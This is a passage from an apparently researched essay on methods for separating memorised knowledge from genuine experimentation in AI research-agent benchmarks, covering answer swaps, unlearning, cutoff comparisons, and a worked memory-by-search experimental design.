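Another test is to change the correct answer so that the remembered one is wrong. Wan and Zhu kept the task description and the laboratory's files word for word, but replaced the true cause of the problem with a different one that scientists had documented in similar cases. To do this, they changed only the simulation's calculations and the answer key. An agent that relied on memory would report the original cause.

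They did this for 11 tasks and ran Opus 5.5 on them. In one, the agent never ran an experiment that involved the changed part, so it had no chance to notice the change. In eight of the other ten, its conclusion matched the new cause. In the remaining two, it either got only the direction right or reached a consistent conclusion without verifying it. The agent did not mention the original study in any run.

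This is good evidence that the conclusions came from the experiments. It is weaker evidence that the test would catch an agent relying on memory, because Opus 5.5 didn't remember any of the original conclusions in the earlier closed-book probe. The test would be more demanding on tasks whose answers a model can recall.

A machine learning version could keep the description of the training-speed task but change the training text so that the record holder's optimiser becomes unstable halfway through. An agent that rebuilt the record holder's script from memory and submitted it without testing would fail, while one that tested it would see the loss rise and try something else. Unlike the invented price list, this change isn't announced, so the agent has no reason to distrust its memory until it looks at the results.

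Wan and Zhu also selected 33 tasks whose decisive data weren't in the starting files, set the experiment budget to zero, and ran Opus 5.5 and a DeepSeek model once on each task. Neither model passed any. With its normal budget, the DeepSeek model passed six, and at least one of the agents in the study passed 28.

The scoring may account for part of that zero. A report fails if it misses any of the task's core items, and some items give credit only for evidence gathered during the run. An agent that remembered the right conclusion could therefore fail for lack of experiments. A zero-budget run would work as a memory test only if the judge scored the conclusion alone.

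Machine learning tasks avoid this problem because the score comes from running the submission. Evaluators could ask the agent to write its training script without running any code, then time the script themselves. Researchers rarely get a fast script right the first time, so an untested script that runs in 16 minutes would be strong evidence of recall. A slow or broken script would be weaker evidence against recall, because an agent can remember a method and still make a coding mistake.

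Hiding names is an easier way to block recall, but the results are harder to interpret. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a small open-weight model pairs of rival scientific accounts, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's, and asked which one was the reinterpretation. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names and 48% with every name replaced, which is about chance. The paper concludes that the model was recalling the episodes rather than judging them.

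However, two of the five episodes were constructed controls, not famous historical cases, and replacing the names cut accuracy on those from 83% to 25%. The model presumably had no history to recall for the controls, so replacing the names must also have removed clues that help with ordinary reasoning. On the Einstein episode, the model was right every time with or without the names. A drop in accuracy after renaming can therefore overstate recall, and the model may still be recalling the history when accuracy doesn't drop.

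Haklay and colleagues mixed the results of the agent's experiments with randomly shuffled versions, varying the shuffled share from zero to 100%. When that share rose above 70%, the agent's accuracy on the case that Claude had memorised fell a good deal, so the agent was evidently using the experiments. At lower shares, accuracy barely changed, which could mean that the agent filled the gaps from memory or that enough of the real signal remained.

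### Equal difficulty before and after the cutoff

These tests require extra runs with altered tasks. Comparing a model's scores on papers from before and after its knowledge cutoff avoids those runs. *InquiTree* (2026) makes this comparison on a pool of 30 papers and reports that agents struggle on the later ones. It concludes that current models are good at retrieving and combining what they have seen but can't yet extrapolate reliably. The comparison alone can't establish that, because later papers may also pose harder problems.

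*FIRE-Bench* tries to hold difficulty constant by rating each task from 1 to 3 on how many design steps it needs, how hard it is to rule out other explanations, and how complex the analysis is. Totals of 3 or 4 count as easy, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as hard. The ratings do not use the agents' scores.

The GPT-5 agent's F1 score on medium tasks fell from 44.5 for earlier papers to 23.1 for later ones, while results on easy and hard tasks were mixed. With the three difficulty levels weighted equally, it scored about 4.6 points lower on later papers, and the o4-mini agent scored about 1.9 points lower. If these differences are real, they would amount to a small memory effect.

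With so few tasks in each group, even the result on medium tasks is uncertain. If the published spreads are standard deviations across tasks, the standard error of GPT-5's 21-point drop is about 11 points, and the true drop could be anywhere from zero to more than 40 points. The same design with more tasks could detect a moderate effect.

The designers also argue that their tasks limit the value of memory, since an agent that has seen the paper must still write code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. But the judge compares only the agent's final conclusion with the paper's. A remembered finding could influence which experiments the agent runs and how it describes an ambiguous result, and the score would not show it.

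The comparison also doesn't control for online search. The designers didn't block access to the original papers. They checked the logs instead and saw no attempts to look them up. If agents had found the later papers online, their scores on those papers would have risen and hidden an advantage from memory on the earlier ones.

### Removing the knowledge

The most direct test is to remove the knowledge from the model and see how much worse it does. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried this with 20 standard algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest path through a network. They used unlearning, which is further training that suppresses specific knowledge, and rewarded the model for readable answers that didn't reveal the target algorithm.

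They then gave the model programming problems that need an algorithm as efficient as the one it had lost. The model could run code, and after a failed attempt it received feedback from a copy of itself. The study used three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, all very small by current standards.

Before unlearning, the two reasoning models among the three solved nearly all the problems. After unlearning, there were nine of the 20 algorithms that none of the three models recovered, in 128 attempts each. The best model's average success rate was then 35.2% without help, 40.5% with a general hint about the approach, and 73.2% with a step-by-step explanation. These models could usually write the code once they had the method, whereas agents in the machine learning hint tests often couldn't. The algorithms are short and well defined, which probably explains much of that difference.

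In a much milder intervention, the researchers also stopped unmodified models from writing the algorithm's name. Success rates fell by 19% to 39%. If a name alone helps that much, a model may benefit considerably from recognising a task even if it can't recite the solution.

Unlearning can make a model look more or less inventive than it is. Some of the knowledge may survive, which inflates the success rate, so Zhao, Luo and colleagues treat that rate as an approximate upper bound. But unlearning can also damage skills the model needs for the task. Given a full step-by-step explanation of Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every link in a network once, the three models succeeded in only 5% to 19% of attempts. They may have found the algorithm hard to program, or unlearning may have damaged their skills, so the success rate isn't a reliable upper bound.

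*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a general test of scientific discovery. Evaluators would make a model unlearn a result and the knowledge that leads directly to it, check for remaining traces, and ask the model to derive the result. A proof checker or a hidden set of tests would verify the answer.

Applying this to the training-speed task would have the same problem as a blocklist. Evaluators would have to suppress what the model learned from every copy and paraphrase of the 15-minute script, and they might well suppress what it learned from the optimiser paper too. Outside evaluators also can't retrain closed models, which include most of the strongest agents.

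Training a model only on older text avoids these problems if no later text gets in. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes such a model, TypewriterLM, and a way to check its cutoff. The researchers asked the model about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how well it predicted text about them. Correct answers about events after the cutoff would suggest a leak. The model's predictions got worse for events around and after the cutoff, as expected if nothing had leaked. The researchers caution that a correct answer about an earlier event could still come from a modern account in the training data.

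A model trained only on text from before the First World War can't write GPU code, so the equivalent for the training-speed task would be a modern model whose training data ended just before the record holder published the script. Training such a model for every task would cost far too much, but developers release models often, and an older model with an earlier cutoff can partly substitute for it.

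### Crossing memory with search

The tests so far either measure memory or vary search. To separate their effects on a score, evaluators have to vary both in the same experiment. They would need familiar tasks, whose answers came out before the model's cutoff, and fresh tasks, whose answers came out several months after it. The same agent would attempt both groups without search, with clean search and with live search. *PACE* compared these kinds of access on a single group of tasks, and no published machine learning benchmark appears to have run all six combinations.

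Let S(group, access) be the agent's average score in one combination. Three differences are then of interest:

gain from reading = S(fresh, clean) − S(fresh, none)

possible leak = S(fresh, live) − S(fresh, clean)

gain from recall = S(familiar, none) − S(fresh, none)

Suppose each group contains 20 training-speed tasks, each with a 40-minute starting script and a published 15-minute script. The table gives invented average times, with scores on the speedrun scale in brackets.

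| Tasks | No search | Clean search | Live search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 22 minutes (0.72) | 20 minutes (0.80) | 17 minutes (0.92) |
| Fresh | 32 minutes (0.32) | 27 minutes (0.52) | 18 minutes (0.88) |

The gain from reading is 0.52 − 0.32 = 0.20, or five minutes. The possible leak is 0.88 − 0.52 = 0.36, and the gain from recall is 0.72 − 0.32 = 0.40. Evaluators who tested only familiar tasks with live search would report 0.92, but the same agent scores 0.52 when it can neither remember the script nor find it.

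The gain from reading measures how much reading helped only if clean search keeps the answer out and the model doesn't already know it. Evaluators can check what the model knows with a title audit and closed-book questions, and drop any fresh task that it recognises. The agent must also have the same time and computing budget with and without search. Reading uses some of that time, so the difference in scores is a net gain. A gain close to zero may only mean that the agent rarely searched, as in *ResearchGym*.

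The familiar tasks are a poor basis for estimating the gain from clean search, which adds only 0.08 there because the agent can already recall much of what it would find. Memory can also guide the search. A model that recalls which optimiser won can look up the older paper that introduced it, and the resulting gain would look like skill at finding related work.

The possible leak equals the effect of contamination only if access to the answer is the sole difference between live search and clean search. But the live web, as with *PACE*, also offers legitimate reading that clean search lacks, so the possible leak may overstate contamination. It could also understate it, if irrelevant pages waste the agent's time. To reduce this uncertainty, the evaluators could have a model label the pages that each live run opened, then compare runs that reached the answer with runs that didn't. That comparison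 would still be imperfect, because agents that find the answer may be better searchers in general.

The estimate of the gain from recall mainly assumes that the two groups of tasks are equally difficult. Ratings like *FIRE-Bench*'s help test this, but a second model provides a better check. Suppose an older model, whose cutoff precedes every answer in both groups, also attempts the tasks without search. It scores 0.24 on the familiar tasks, averaging 34 minutes, and 0.16 on the fresh ones, averaging 36. It can't recall either set of answers, so the gap of 0.08 suggests that the familiar tasks are slightly easier. Subtracting it leaves 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32 as the gain from recall. This correction assumes that the difference in difficulty changes both models' scores by the same amount, but a much weaker model's scores might not show the difference at all.

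Even the corrected figure includes more than contamination. A model trained after the 15-minute script came out has probably also read later papers about the same techniques, and knowing those techniques well is legitimate. Closed-book probes can help separate this knowledge from contamination. If the gain is concentrated on tasks where the model can recite the winning method and its settings, answer-specific knowledge is the likely cause. A gain spread evenly across the familiar tasks more plausibly comes from better knowledge of the field.

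The three differences also can't be summed to explain the full score. Switching from clean to live search raises the score by 0.12 on familiar tasks and by 0.36 on fresh ones, because an agent that remembers the answer gains less from finding it. Adding the gain from recall to the possible leak would therefore count some of the same knowledge twice.

The estimates would also differ in precision. The reading and leak figures come from comparing the same tasks under different conditions, so variation in difficulty largely cancels out. If the gain from reading had a standard deviation of 0.15 across tasks, 20 tasks would give a standard error of 0.15/√20, or about 0.03. The recall figure comes from comparing different tasks. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, two groups of 20 tasks would give a standard error of 0.25 × √(2/20), or about 0.08. A recall gain of 0.40 would be clear, but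 one of 0.10 would be hard to tell from zero.

Running each task three times in each combination would take 360 runs, or 2,880 GPU-hours at eight hours each. Evaluators who care only about reading could run just the fresh tasks, without search and with clean search. That would take a third of the GPU-hours, plus a much smaller number to probe the model's memory.
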